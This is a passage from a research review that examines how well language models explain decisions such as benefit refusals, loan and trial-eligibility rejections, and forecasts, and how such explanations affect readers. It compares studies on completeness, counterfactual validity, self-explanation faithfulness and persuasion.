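On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions came with an incomplete justification, one that omitted or got wrong something the rules required. The rate ranged from 24.8% for the best language model to 76.7% for the worst. Among correct answers, the best of 17 existing evaluators scored an AUROC of only 0.58 at telling complete from incomplete justifications. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.70 when wrong answers were included and 0.53 when they weren't, so much of its higher score came from detecting wrong decisions. A smaller model that Zhao and colleagues trained for this task reached 0.69. Their labels are imperfect, matching human reviewers' judgments on 84.2% of the 360 responses checked.

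Completeness and recourse are different goals. Telling the SNAP applicant only about the half-time course doesn't mention the missing exemption, but leaving the course would still remove that obstacle. Arunkumar found that 23% of the explanations with recourse validity were incomplete. Conversely, a complete explanation may list only facts that the applicant can't change.

### Remedies, from weakest to strongest

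Arunkumar tried the full range of remedies on three small open models. The table gives recourse validity in the several-reason cases.

| Instruction or information | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short note for the log | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Tell the person exactly what to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
| Explain to the person, at any length | 59% | 37% | 53% |
| Short note naming every rule | 79% | 84% | 55% |
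| Mention this computed change, the smallest that works | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| Explain all of these computed reasons | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Asking the model directly for the change made almost no difference. A model that has detected only the assets will presumably recommend reducing them, however the question is worded. Explanations written to the applicant instead of for a log did better mainly because they were allowed to be longer. When Arunkumar kept the limit of four sentences, switching the audience changed the rates by at most four points.

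Adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for every rule raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 points for all 14 open models that had started below 90%. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI had little room to improve and gained at most five points. Arunkumar also ran two open models with both the added sentence and more reasoning. Their recourse validity reached 97% and 98%, and between 84% and 90% on refusals with four or more reasons.

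The explanations also became longer and less accurate. Small open models cited 4.6 facts on average, up from 3.3, and for 10 of the 11 models a larger share of those facts were irrelevant to the refusal. For Gemma-3-12B, the share of cited facts that were part of a reason for the refusal fell from 90% to 75%. Applicants might therefore try to change things that had not caused the refusal.

Recourse validity can't detect irrelevant facts in an explanation, because an explanation that cites every changeable fact on the application always passes. Gemma-3-12B scored 81% when asked for every reason without seeing the rules, close to the 84% it scored with them. An organisation that uses this measure as a target should also count the irrelevant facts, as Arunkumar does.

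Supplying the computed reasons avoids most of this trade-off. For Qwen3-14B, 98% of explanations then gave recourse and 98% of the cited facts were relevant. Supplying only the smallest working change did less well, partly because the models sometimes offered the change as advice rather than as a reason, and because Qwen3-14B sometimes missed a fact when reading the explanation.

An agency can compute reasons only if a program can run its rules. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) describe a system in which language models write rules as code and a solver then applies them. Their company, Aethis, is deploying this system, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison. They tested decisions, not explanations, on rules with nested exceptions. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 invented spacecraft certification cases correctly, and by April its error rate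 had fallen from about 10% to 1.5% under the same model name. The change came without notice, so an agency that relied on a language model to find every reason would have to keep retesting it. Encoded rules stay the same until somebody edits them, although the encoding can be wrong too.

Naming every reason isn't always desirable. A full list would tell someone trying to break into a computer system more about its defences. US guidance on credit refusals suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. For benefit refusals, Arunkumar recommends giving every reason or at least saying that more than one applies. Although the study didn't test the shorter statement, it would stop the family from assuming that its assets were the only obstacle.

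### Advice followed as written

Recourse validity tests only whether some change to the cited facts would lead to approval. An explanation might cite both the family's assets and its home as grounds for refusal but recommend only reducing the assets. It would pass because changing both facts leads to approval, but a family that followed the advice would still be ineligible. An explanation could also pass while recommending the wrong new value, or none.

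To measure the difference, Arunkumar had Qwen3-14B list the changes that each explanation proposed, then ran the rule system with exactly those changes. When the three small models were asked to tell the person what to change, 81% to 86% of their explanations proposed something usable. The changes led to approval in only 17% to 21% of cases, although 25% to 34% of the same explanations had recourse validity. Under this prompt, advice from explanations that passed the recourse validity test worked about 60% of the time, compared with at most 2% for those that failed.

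Thirteen models also wrote explanations to the applicant with no length limit. Their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of cases, compared with recourse validity of 37% to 95%. Some of this gap arises because the models were asked why the agency had refused the application, and an explanation that gave the reasons clearly without proposing new values would count as a failure. Many readers could work out that assets above a limit need to go below it.

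When the models received the smallest working change, some advice succeeded even though the explanation had failed the recourse validity test. In all 83 such cases, the explanation recommended changing a fact that it did not present as a reason. Evaluators who want to know whether people get approved should therefore test the advice itself wherever possible.

### How much weight the study can bear

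The basic claim needs little experimental support. Under the housing rules, a family with two independent obstacles cannot qualify by removing only one, and the proof covers every rule system of this kind. The rates are less secure because they come from one single-author preprint, and nobody seems to have replicated it or published a reply.

Each rule system simplifies the real regulations by leaving out some exceptions, and some of the encoded rules already lag behind changes in the law. Arunkumar warns against using the benefit programs to advise applicants. The exact answer is therefore exact only for the program, and a caseworker might decide differently.

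The results also depend on how a language model interpreted each explanation. Arunkumar labelled 200 explanations by hand, and the labels matched Qwen3-14B's for 95% of them. Where they differed, Qwen3-14B usually gave the more favourable label, so the true rates may be slightly lower. A second language model also agreed closely with the first. Nobody checked the separate step that extracts proposed changes by hand, so the figures for advice followed as written are the least well supported in the study.

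Arunkumar tested the explanations on six language models instead of people. Each model read an explanation of a refusal that had several reasons, then chose which facts to change. When the explanation gave one reason, the models' choices covered every reason in 1% to 4% of trials. When it gave all the reasons, the figure ranged from 11% to 96%, depending on the model. A person might be more likely than these models to suspect other reasons, or might call the agency to ask about them.

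The closest evidence from human participants is in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025). Participants played career counsellors who read a student's rejection letter from an internship and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying. Letters that listed the most influential inputs led to about as many successful applications as letters that gave a specific counterfactual change. When the course timetable made the suggested change slow to carry out, students got in sooner if their counsellors had the list. Showing two alternative changes raised the success rate, but those students still got in later than students whose counsellors had the list.

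According to Arunkumar, each rejection in that experiment had a single reason, so a truthful letter could not mislead the counsellors in the way the housing explanation would mislead the family. Researchers could repeat the task with rejections that have two or three independent reasons and count how many people fix only the problem named in the letter.

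## Tests of language models explaining their own decisions

Arunkumar could check an explanation of a housing refusal against the written housing rules. When a language model makes the decision itself, there are no written rules to check against, but an investigator can ask the model what would have changed its decision, make that change, and see whether it decides differently.

Suppose the bank replaces its loan formula with a language model, and the model refuses the invented applicant with an income of 45. The test has three steps.

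1. The model decides the application.
2. The investigator asks the model to alter the application so that it would have approved it. The model suggests, for example, an income of 60.
3. The investigator submits the altered application in a new conversation, and the model decides again.

If the model approves, the change is valid. If it refuses again, the change is invalid, although income may still have been what mattered.

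### Why the altered case needs a new conversation

When the altered application is tested in the original conversation, the model's input still includes its earlier refusal and the request for a change that would lead to approval. The model may approve the application only because approval is consistent with those messages. A real applicant would reapply without that history, so approval in the original conversation is poor evidence that the new application would be approved.

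Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured how much the conversation history matters. They tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets, including loan and medical treatment decisions, income predictions from census records, film reviews and school mathematics. Each model had to change the input so that its own answer would change to a specified alternative.

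In one mathematics problem, a box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans. Its weight triples, rises by 2 pounds and then doubles, which gives 16 pounds. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters solved this correctly. When the researchers asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, the model changed the starting weight to 3 pounds. That gives 22, and a starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have given 25. When the model received the revised problem afresh, it answered 26.

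The table shows some of the largest differences between the two ways of testing, as the share of changes that produced the requested answer.

| Model and task | New conversation | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, mathematics | 0% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 27B, mathematics | 6% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, income | 67% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, loans, treatment and similar decisions | 90% | 77% |
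| DeepSeek-R1 32B, film reviews | 92% | 54% |

A tester who stayed in the same conversation would have credited Mistral Small with a skill it lacked. But the conversation history doesn't always make the model look more capable, so a tendency to be consistent can't be the whole explanation.

No model produced valid changes to the mathematics problems more than 13% of the time in a new conversation, while six of the seven produced valid changes to film reviews at least 84% of the time. A changed mathematics problem must have one exact number as its answer, whereas a review only has to become positive or negative.

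### How far a change overshoots

A model can easily produce a valid counterfactual by changing the input a great deal. An income of a million dollars would probably satisfy any lender, but that figure wouldn't show the applicant what this lender requires. To measure how much a model overshoots, an investigator has to know the smallest change that would have worked.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne and colleagues chose tasks small enough to find this out exactly.

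| Question for the model | Inputs | Possible cases |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn more than $50,000? | Age, education | 1,920 |
| Does this house cost more than $1.5 million? | Floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 1,600 |
| Does this person have coronary heart disease? | Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 1,936 |

Seven models each decided every possible case, so for each case it was possible to look up the closest one that the same model decided the other way. Three were commercial (GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7) and four were open, with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

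For distance they used Gower's measure, which divides each change by the input's full range and averages the results over all inputs. If x is the original case, x′ the model's altered case and x* the closest case that would have worked, then

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*).

In an invented example, a house has 2,500 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and increasing its floor area to 5,500 square feet would be enough to change the model's answer. That change has a distance of 0.08. Raising all four inputs to the highest values in the dataset has a distance of 0.66, so its excess distance is 0.58.

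When the researchers simply asked o3 for a change, its suggestions were always valid on all three tasks. Their average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. To raise a house's price above $1.5 million, o3 suggested the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Across all models and tasks, an average of only 2.9% of suggestions matched a smallest working change.

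The researchers also asked for the smallest change that would alter the decision, and told the models how they would measure its size. The models then made changes that were too small, and average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. For o3 it fell to around 40%, although its valid suggestions were very close to the smallest possible, with an average excess distance of 0.02 or less. Exact matches rose to 14.9% on average, but no model reached 32% on any task.

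Mayne and colleagues found that unstable decisions explain few of the failures. They reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed changes failed under every wording. Difficulty with the arithmetic may have held back some models, but o3 always identified the nearest of four candidate cases when the researchers tested it on distances alone.

The models did not seem to try to predict their own decisions. The researchers read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while altering houses. The reasoning compared distances correctly but never addressed whether the model's own decision would change, and it often referred to the decision boundary of some other model. This evidence is only suggestive, because written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reaches its answer. Instructing the model to predict its own decisions raised its validity on house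 prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

The validity figures also don't distinguish near misses from wild guesses, as the researchers acknowledge. If a bank's model approves at 50, suggestions of 49 and 46 both count as failures, even though 49 would tell the applicant nearly everything they need to know and 46 would be much less useful.

### Whether larger models do better

Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance on their tasks. A newer study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. They then changed the text as little as possible to reverse their own judgment,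 and judged the new version separately.

The table gives the share of changes that reversed the judgment with the basic prompt.

| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 80.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94.0% | 93.7% |

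Across all settings, doubling a model's size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Larger models also made a higher share of their edits to words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the correct label.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tend to produce valid changes more often, but their results mostly show the opposite. With the basic prompt and a new conversation, the larger model in a family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons and worse in five. In three of those 12, the smaller model had rarely produced an altered case. Without these three, the larger model did better in nine of 15, a much weaker trend than Kalyvas and colleagues found.

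The results differ partly because the two groups tested different ranges of model sizes. The smallest open model that Mayne and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters, and much of the improvement that Kalyvas and colleagues measured occurs in models smaller than that. On film reviews, the Llama family gained 77 points between 1 and 8 billion parameters and under three points between 8 and 70 billion. For large models and unrestricted changes, both groups broadly agree that most suggestions work.

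The studies' results differ for small changes. Kalyvas and colleagues asked for minimal edits too, and their largest models still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" is a tiny edit that makes a review much more positive, so the model doesn't need to predict where its decision boundary lies. To make the smallest change to a house's details that alters its answer, the model has to predict fairly precisely how many square feet that would take.

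Kalyvas and colleagues also used a different measure. They measured how much of the original text each edit preserved, not whether a smaller edit would have worked, and they caution that their edits may not be the smallest possible. In their example, a model reverses its judgment of a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" by rewriting all three criticisms, though rewriting one or two might have been enough.

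The results are therefore compatible. Larger models seem better at identifying the words that their judgments depend on, but they may still fail to identify how much a number must change to alter a decision. Running the ten Llama and Qwen models on the three tasks with known boundaries would test this directly.

### Asking for the reasons first

To help their models, Kalyvas and colleagues asked them to list the words that caused the judgment and then to change only a minimal set of those words. Of the three prompts they tried, this one preserved the most text in 15 of 20 settings. It also produced the largest share of edits to words the annotators had marked, again in 15 of 20 settings.

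Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt makes the edits look more human but also makes them less faithful, meaning less likely to reverse the model's judgment. Their results only partly support this. The prompt did worse than asking for the edit in the same conversation as the original judgment, which gave the highest success rate in 12 of the 20 settings. But it beat the basic prompt in 11 settings, and its average success rate was 63%, against 62% for the basic prompt. It did worse than the basic prompt with each of the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. The conclusion seems justified for those models, since their edits also looked better to people.

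Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also got mixed results when they asked models to give reasons first. Validity on mathematics rose from 0% to over 70% for Mistral Small, but validity on loans, treatment and similar decisions fell from 90% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Feedback may help more. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) let a language model revise its edit repeatedly, using information such as the confidence of the model whose prediction it is trying to change. They report a better balance between validity and minimality than three existing methods achieved. This makes the suggested change more useful, but success after repeated feedback does not show that a model could locate its own decision boundary without it.

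### When the alteration also has to make sense

In medicine, a change that reverses the answer is useful only if it could plausibly occur. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions from a medical exam dataset. Each model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a specified different answer correct, then answer the new question.

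One question was about the dose of a blood thinner for a patient weighing 50 kilograms. When MedGemma 27B changed the weight to 100 kilograms, its answer doubled from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In another case, GPT-4o mini tried to change its answer about the most specific sign of a bowel disease by changing the patient from a man to a woman. The change was realistic, but the model gave the same answer.

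Only 228 of the 900 attempts, or 25.3%, counted as valid. MedGemma did best, with 63.3%, although it answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly. Factors other than self-knowledge also affect this gap. The researchers always set the target to the first option that differed from the model's answer, and there may be no small, realistic change that leads to that option. They also counted badly formatted replies as failures, and language models rather than clinicians judged whether the changes were realistic.

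### Rejections that outlive their reasons

Hospitals use matching systems to decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial, based on the patient's record and the trial's entry criteria. If a system rejects a patient and gives its reasons, it should accept the patient once those reasons no longer apply.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested this on several systems in which a language model makes the decision. The researchers had a language model rewrite each rejected patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied. Another language model discarded faulty rewrites, and the matching system then judged the rest.

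The best system, GPT-4.1 with step-by-step reasoning, reversed its rejection in 65.0% of cases, and the worst did so in 26.6%. A simpler GPT-4.1 system did so in 48.9%. Explicitly asking it to list every change needed for eligibility raised this only to 57.7%.

A clinician who checked a sample of the rewritten records found about 80% of them valid. If every faulty rewrite left the rejection in place, which is the assumption most favourable to the best system, that system would have reversed about 81% of its rejections on the valid rewrites. It would still have kept nearly a fifth of those rejections, even though the rewrites had removed its stated reasons for them.

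A rejection may persist after the rewrite because the system stated a true reason but left out another, as in the housing explanation that mentioned only the family's assets, or because the stated reason had no influence on the decision. The flip rate can't distinguish these cases, but an investigator could begin to tell them apart by asking the system for its reasons again after the rewrite. If it now cites a criterion that the patient already failed before the rewrite, its first explanation was probably incomplete.

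### Computing the decision and its reasons together

The researchers' own system, VERDICT, avoids the problem by taking the decision away from the language model.

1. A language model breaks the trial's criteria into single conditions, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory value, and records how they combine.
2. It searches the patient's record for evidence on each condition. Where the record has none, a written policy may supply a default value; otherwise the condition stays unresolved.
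3. A solver checks whether the patient's facts can satisfy the criteria. It may choose any value for an unresolved condition, so missing information does not block a patient unless a policy makes it do so.
4. If the patient is ineligible, the solver finds the smallest number of facts that would have to be different.
5. A language model puts the decision, the assumptions and the facts that would change the result into words.

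Suppose a trial accepts people with stage IV cancer who take no blood thinners, and a patient has stage III cancer and takes one. The solver reports that both facts would have to change. It can't omit the blood thinner, because changing the stage alone would not meet the criteria. The result is still not recourse, since nobody would want their cancer to advance in order to join a trial.

The same formal criteria produce both the decision and the reasons, so changing the listed facts must reverse the decision. This is proven for the formal version of the case, and it holds for the actual case only if the language model translated the criteria and the record correctly. Even then, the final step could misstate the solver's result.

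Using GPT-5 mini for translation, VERDICT's decisions differed from the official judgments on 59 of 363 pairs of patients and trials. The researchers attribute ten of these differences to mistranslated text and 31 to missing information, where VERDICT's assumptions differed from those behind the official judgments. VERDICT was still more accurate than the systems that left the decision to a language model. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false matches, was 0.83 out of 1, and the best of those systems scored 0.78.

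The patients were synthetic, and their records are probably tidier than real hospital notes. Real notes would be harder to translate, and VERDICT has no guarantee for the translation step. If a test rewrites the patient's notes, the language model also has to read them again, so VERDICT could fail the test even if its solver made no mistake.

### Money-laundering alerts and a borrowed yardstick

Banks must also decide which automatic alerts about possible money laundering deserve investigation. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built a system in which a language model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating an alert and cites evidence for its recommendation. The system then proposes small changes to the alert that should alter the recommendation, such as removing a link to a risky account.

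The system found a working change for 28% of alerts using a language model alone, 41% when it could retrieve evidence, and 58% when it also checked its proposed changes.

These figures show how often a separate validator, which could be a set of rules or a simple scoring model, judged that a change worked, not how often the language model reversed its own decision. A change could count if it shifted the validator's risk score enough, even if the recommendation stayed the same. The full system also uses a validator to accept or reject its proposals before reporting them, so some of the rise from 0.41 to 0.58 comes from this filtering.

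The data were also synthetic. The main dataset contains 20,000 alerts, which its creators generated with a statistical model fitted to a Danish bank's confidential records. Torres and colleagues converted its labels of suspicious or normal activity into recommendations to escalate or dismiss, and assigned borderline cases to monitoring. They did not use investigators' actual decisions as the standard. They also don't name the language models, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

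In another test, the researchers removed an important piece of evidence and ran the language model again. They counted how often it stopped citing that evidence and adjusted its reasoning or decision as expected. The rate was 0.57 without the checks and 0.76 with them. This is closer to a test of the language model's own explanation because it measures how that model responds. But the system automatically rejects citations of evidence that the model did not receive, which makes it easy to meet the requirement that the model stop citing the removed evidence.

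### Behaviour and internal process

If the bank's language model refuses an application with an income of 45 and approves it with an income of 60 in a new conversation, its decision on that application depends on income. This fact about the model's behaviour can be useful to an applicant or an auditor, but it doesn't show that the decision was right. In one of Kalyvas and colleagues' examples, a model wrongly judges that a dog must be chasing a ball across a field because "an animal is running outside". The model then changes the animal to a cat, and this change does reverse its judgment.

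The test also does not check the model's stated reason. Whatever reason it gives, the model might merely have learned to associate round figures with approval. Trying an income of 61 would help to check this, and further variations could rule out other explanations, but no number of such tests can distinguish between two internal processes that give the same output for every input.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake that depended on the names of a function's inputs. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B misread a short computer function that produces random numbers, giving its range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. Other names that suggest a range also caused the mistake, while neutral names suppressed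 it.

This is good evidence that the names misled the model, and the repetition makes it much stronger than a single new judgment would be. But Karvonen and colleagues claim only to explain the model's behaviour, not the computation inside it. They also gave other language models three tools that read a model's internal activity, and asked them to predict whether particular edits would change its behaviour. Predictions made with any of the tools were no better than those made from the conversation alone.

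Mayne and colleagues suggested that models are bad at predicting their own behavior because ordinary training never rewards them for doing it. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the measured effects of edits to prompts, and the models became better at predicting how new edits would affect them, including edits to prompts from a different source. The researchers do not treat this as proof of introspection, because a model could learn general patterns in what influences language models and apply them to itself, much as an outside observer would.

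A model that can predict what influences its answer may still leave that influence out of its explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by inserting a word or phrase into a question and recording whether the model's answer changes and whether its explanation mentions the insertion. One example asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding "secretly" changes the answer from being helpful to taking credit, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. The score is the correlation, over many questions, between whether the insertion changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it, so a model that mentions every insertion, or none, scores zero.

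Two models with 8 billion parameters learned to predict which insertions changed their answers, but their explanations still rarely mentioned those insertions. When the researchers directly rewarded the models for mentioning an insertion only if it had changed the answer, the score rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. The skill transferred to new questions but hardly to new kinds of insertion. Llama 3.1 8B showed slight transfer from random words to statements of the user's opinion, and Qwen3 8B showed none.

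Cheah and colleagues describe the observed influence of a word as a stand-in for the model's internal computation. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a substitute, training models on "pseudo-faithful" explanations because fully faithful ones are unavailable. Models trained in these ways may report more accurately what influences them, but the training rewards them only for reporting influences that someone has thought to test.

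## Experiments on what written rationales do to readers

A refused loan applicant usually can't rerun the bank's model and has to work out from the letter alone what the bank would decide if their income or debt were different. Even an accurate rationale is of little use to a reader who draws the wrong conclusions from it. Researchers study what readers conclude by comparing people who have read a rationale with people who haven't, or the same people before and after reading one.

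### Predicting the answer to a changed question

The most direct experiment tests counterfactual simulatability. Hong and Roth (2026) ran such a test with 28 student volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* The students saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

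Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with the explanation, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Practice may account for part of both increases, because the explanation always came in the second phase.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve predictions for both people and language models. That conclusion seems too strong for people, because Hong and Roth report no significance test for the two-point gain, and the gain varied with the kind of follow-up question.

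| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Original question with a changed condition | 36% | 40% |
| Original question with background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Original question with a key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
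| Original question with a word such as "all" made weaker or stronger | 82% | 84% |

The changed conditions are the most similar to suggested input changes, because GPT-4 wrote them to reverse the original answer. For example, one question asks whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan, and in the follow-up the sea is 4,000 metres higher. Even with the explanation, the students did worse than chance on these questions.

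Participants' comments suggest why. According to one explanation, a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The follow-up then changed a condition, so the participant couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would still answer yes. A loan applicant would have the same difficulty with a letter that recommends a higher income but doesn't mention debt.

Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up, but they could mislead readers. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer.

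### Language models as stand-ins for readers

Hong and Roth also gave the prediction task to two language models, and the gains were much larger, about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. But the language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the students always had to choose.

This difference in the rules accounts for much of the gap. In one condition, GPT-3.5 predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7% when it could read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, but the share of questions it attempted also rose, from 56.6% to 91.4%. On the questions it attempted, accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%.

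When people and a language model judged the same items, their predictions matched 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Random guessing would produce a match 50% of the time. Results from language-model readers, including the six that Arunkumar used to test refusal letters, are therefore weak evidence about what people would do.

A second study by the same researchers, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), used GPT-5 mini instead of human participants. GPT-5 mini predicted how each of three small open models would answer a question about a Wikipedia passage, with and without an explanation of that model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation changed the share of exactly correct predictions, as a range across the three models.

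| Explanation | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Most influential words, in a fixed template | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Computed influences, reworded by GPT-4o mini | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Model's own justification, written after its answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Model's own reasoning, written before its answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Rewording the computed influences made them more fluent but removed most of the benefit that the plain sentence template gave. This is a reason to be cautious about systems that use a language model only to make computed results easier to read.

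Most of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning apparently came from information about the passage, which would help in predicting any competent model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Similarly, a letter explaining that lenders dislike debt could help an applicant predict what many banks will do without revealing much about the bank that refused the loan.

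### Five tests on energy forecasts

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked whether well-written explanations help with several tasks. They trained a model to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks' use, the time of year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then turned the SHAP values for 60 forecasts into short explanations. Explanations from the same procedure had received high ratings for plausibility, coherence and clarity in an earlier study.

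The same two language models also acted as the readers, making 2,730 judgments. No people took part, and the explanations described feature attributions, not suggested changes. In each task, the readers had the inputs and the forecast, and usually the SHAP values and the forecasting model's overall error figures.

| Task | Accuracy without and with explanation | Confidence (1–5) without and with explanation |
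|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7%, 39.2% | 3.81, 3.92 |
| Same task, in the experiment with a placebo | 45.0%, 47.9% | 3.81, 3.95 |
| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3%, 57.9% | 3.97, 4.00 |
| Estimate the error after seeing five examples, with or without explanations | 36.4%, 40.5% | 3.57, 3.57 |
| Recognise a forecast from normal inputs as reliable | 95.0%, 98.3% | 3.98, 3.99 |
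| Recognise a forecast from abnormal inputs as unreliable | 30.0%, 15.0% | 3.82, 3.89 |

The individual tasks provide only thin evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract that explanations inflated confidence. Only the placebo experiment found a significant increase due to the explanation itself, of 0.14 points on a five-point scale. In the first task, most of the rise in confidence came with the SHAP values and error figures, which brought it from 3.33 with the inputs alone to 3.81. With everything included, it reached 3.92.

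The abstract also attributes the increase to the presence of text, whatever the text contains. The placebo was a real explanation, but of a different week's forecast. Readers who received it had an average confidence of 3.90, which was not significantly different from the 3.95 with the correct explanation. However, the placebo's increase over no explanation also just missed significance (p = 0.051). The results are consistent with the abstract's claim but do not establish it. They do suggest that the language models did not check the text closely against the SHAP values they were given.

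No task showed a significant improvement in accuracy, but estimating a forecast's error is a poor test of these explanations, because knowing which inputs raised or lowered a forecast reveals little about how wrong it was. The errors fell into four bands, and 29 of the 60 forecasts were in the same one. A reader who always chose that band would have been right 48.3% of the time, more often than the language models were in any version of the task. Accuracy with the full set of information and an explanation also differed between experiments, from 39.2% in one to 47.9% in the next, which is a bigger difference than any explanation made within either experiment.

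Predicting the effect of changed inputs is closer to the loan case. The researchers altered the three most influential inputs, for example by raising or lowering an earlier week's consumption by 25%, and reran the model. Readers predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay within 5%. Their accuracy was 4.6 points higher with the explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of a correct answer runs from a fifth lower to more than double, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit.

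### Explanations of forecasts from abnormal inputs

In the last task, Lukassen and colleagues falsified the household's recent history, making earlier consumption unusually low in cold seasons and unusually high in warm ones, then reran the forecasting model. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explained the resulting forecasts from the new SHAP values. Their explanations accurately described how the model had used the false history but presented it as sensible.

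The readers detected 30% of these unreliable forecasts without explanations but only 15% with them. With explanations, they also became slightly more likely to call normal forecasts reliable. The explanations therefore seem to have made them more willing to accept any forecast, which was harmful mainly when the inputs were abnormal. If half of all forecasts came from abnormal inputs, as in this experiment, explanations would lower overall accuracy from 62.5% to 56.7%.

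This is the study's strongest result, and a faithfulness test would not predict it, because each explanation could be faithful to the forecasting model and still make the model's mistake harder to notice. Lukassen and colleagues suggest computing a separate warning when inputs are far from the training data and displaying it before the explanation, but they did not test whether this works. They expect people to be more susceptible to fluent text than language models are, which is plausible but untested.

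### More persuasive explanations for people

Martens and colleagues' surveys showed that people often find a language model's stories convincing, but a convincing story doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) measured the decisions of 320 people recruited online. Half judged whether someone earned above a certain income, using the same census data as Fredes and Vitrià, and the other half judged whether a student would pass a course.

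Each person saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction, made 20 decisions, and learned after each one whether it was right. There were 40 people in each of four groups for each dataset:

- The first group saw only the prediction.
- The second also saw a neutral explanation.
- The third saw an explanation written in a persuasive style.
- The fourth saw an extremely persuasive explanation, which in practice included exaggerated and manipulative language.

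The researchers predicted that more persuasion would lower accuracy and increase agreement with GPT-4o, but neither prediction held. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). Agreement was significantly higher with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, but it dropped somewhat with the most extreme ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

The increased agreement didn't help, even though GPT-4o was right about 67% to 76% of the time. A later analysis suggests why. People who saw only the prediction agreed with GPT-4o more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, agreement rose about as much for wrong predictions as for right ones, and in some groups it rose more for wrong ones. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

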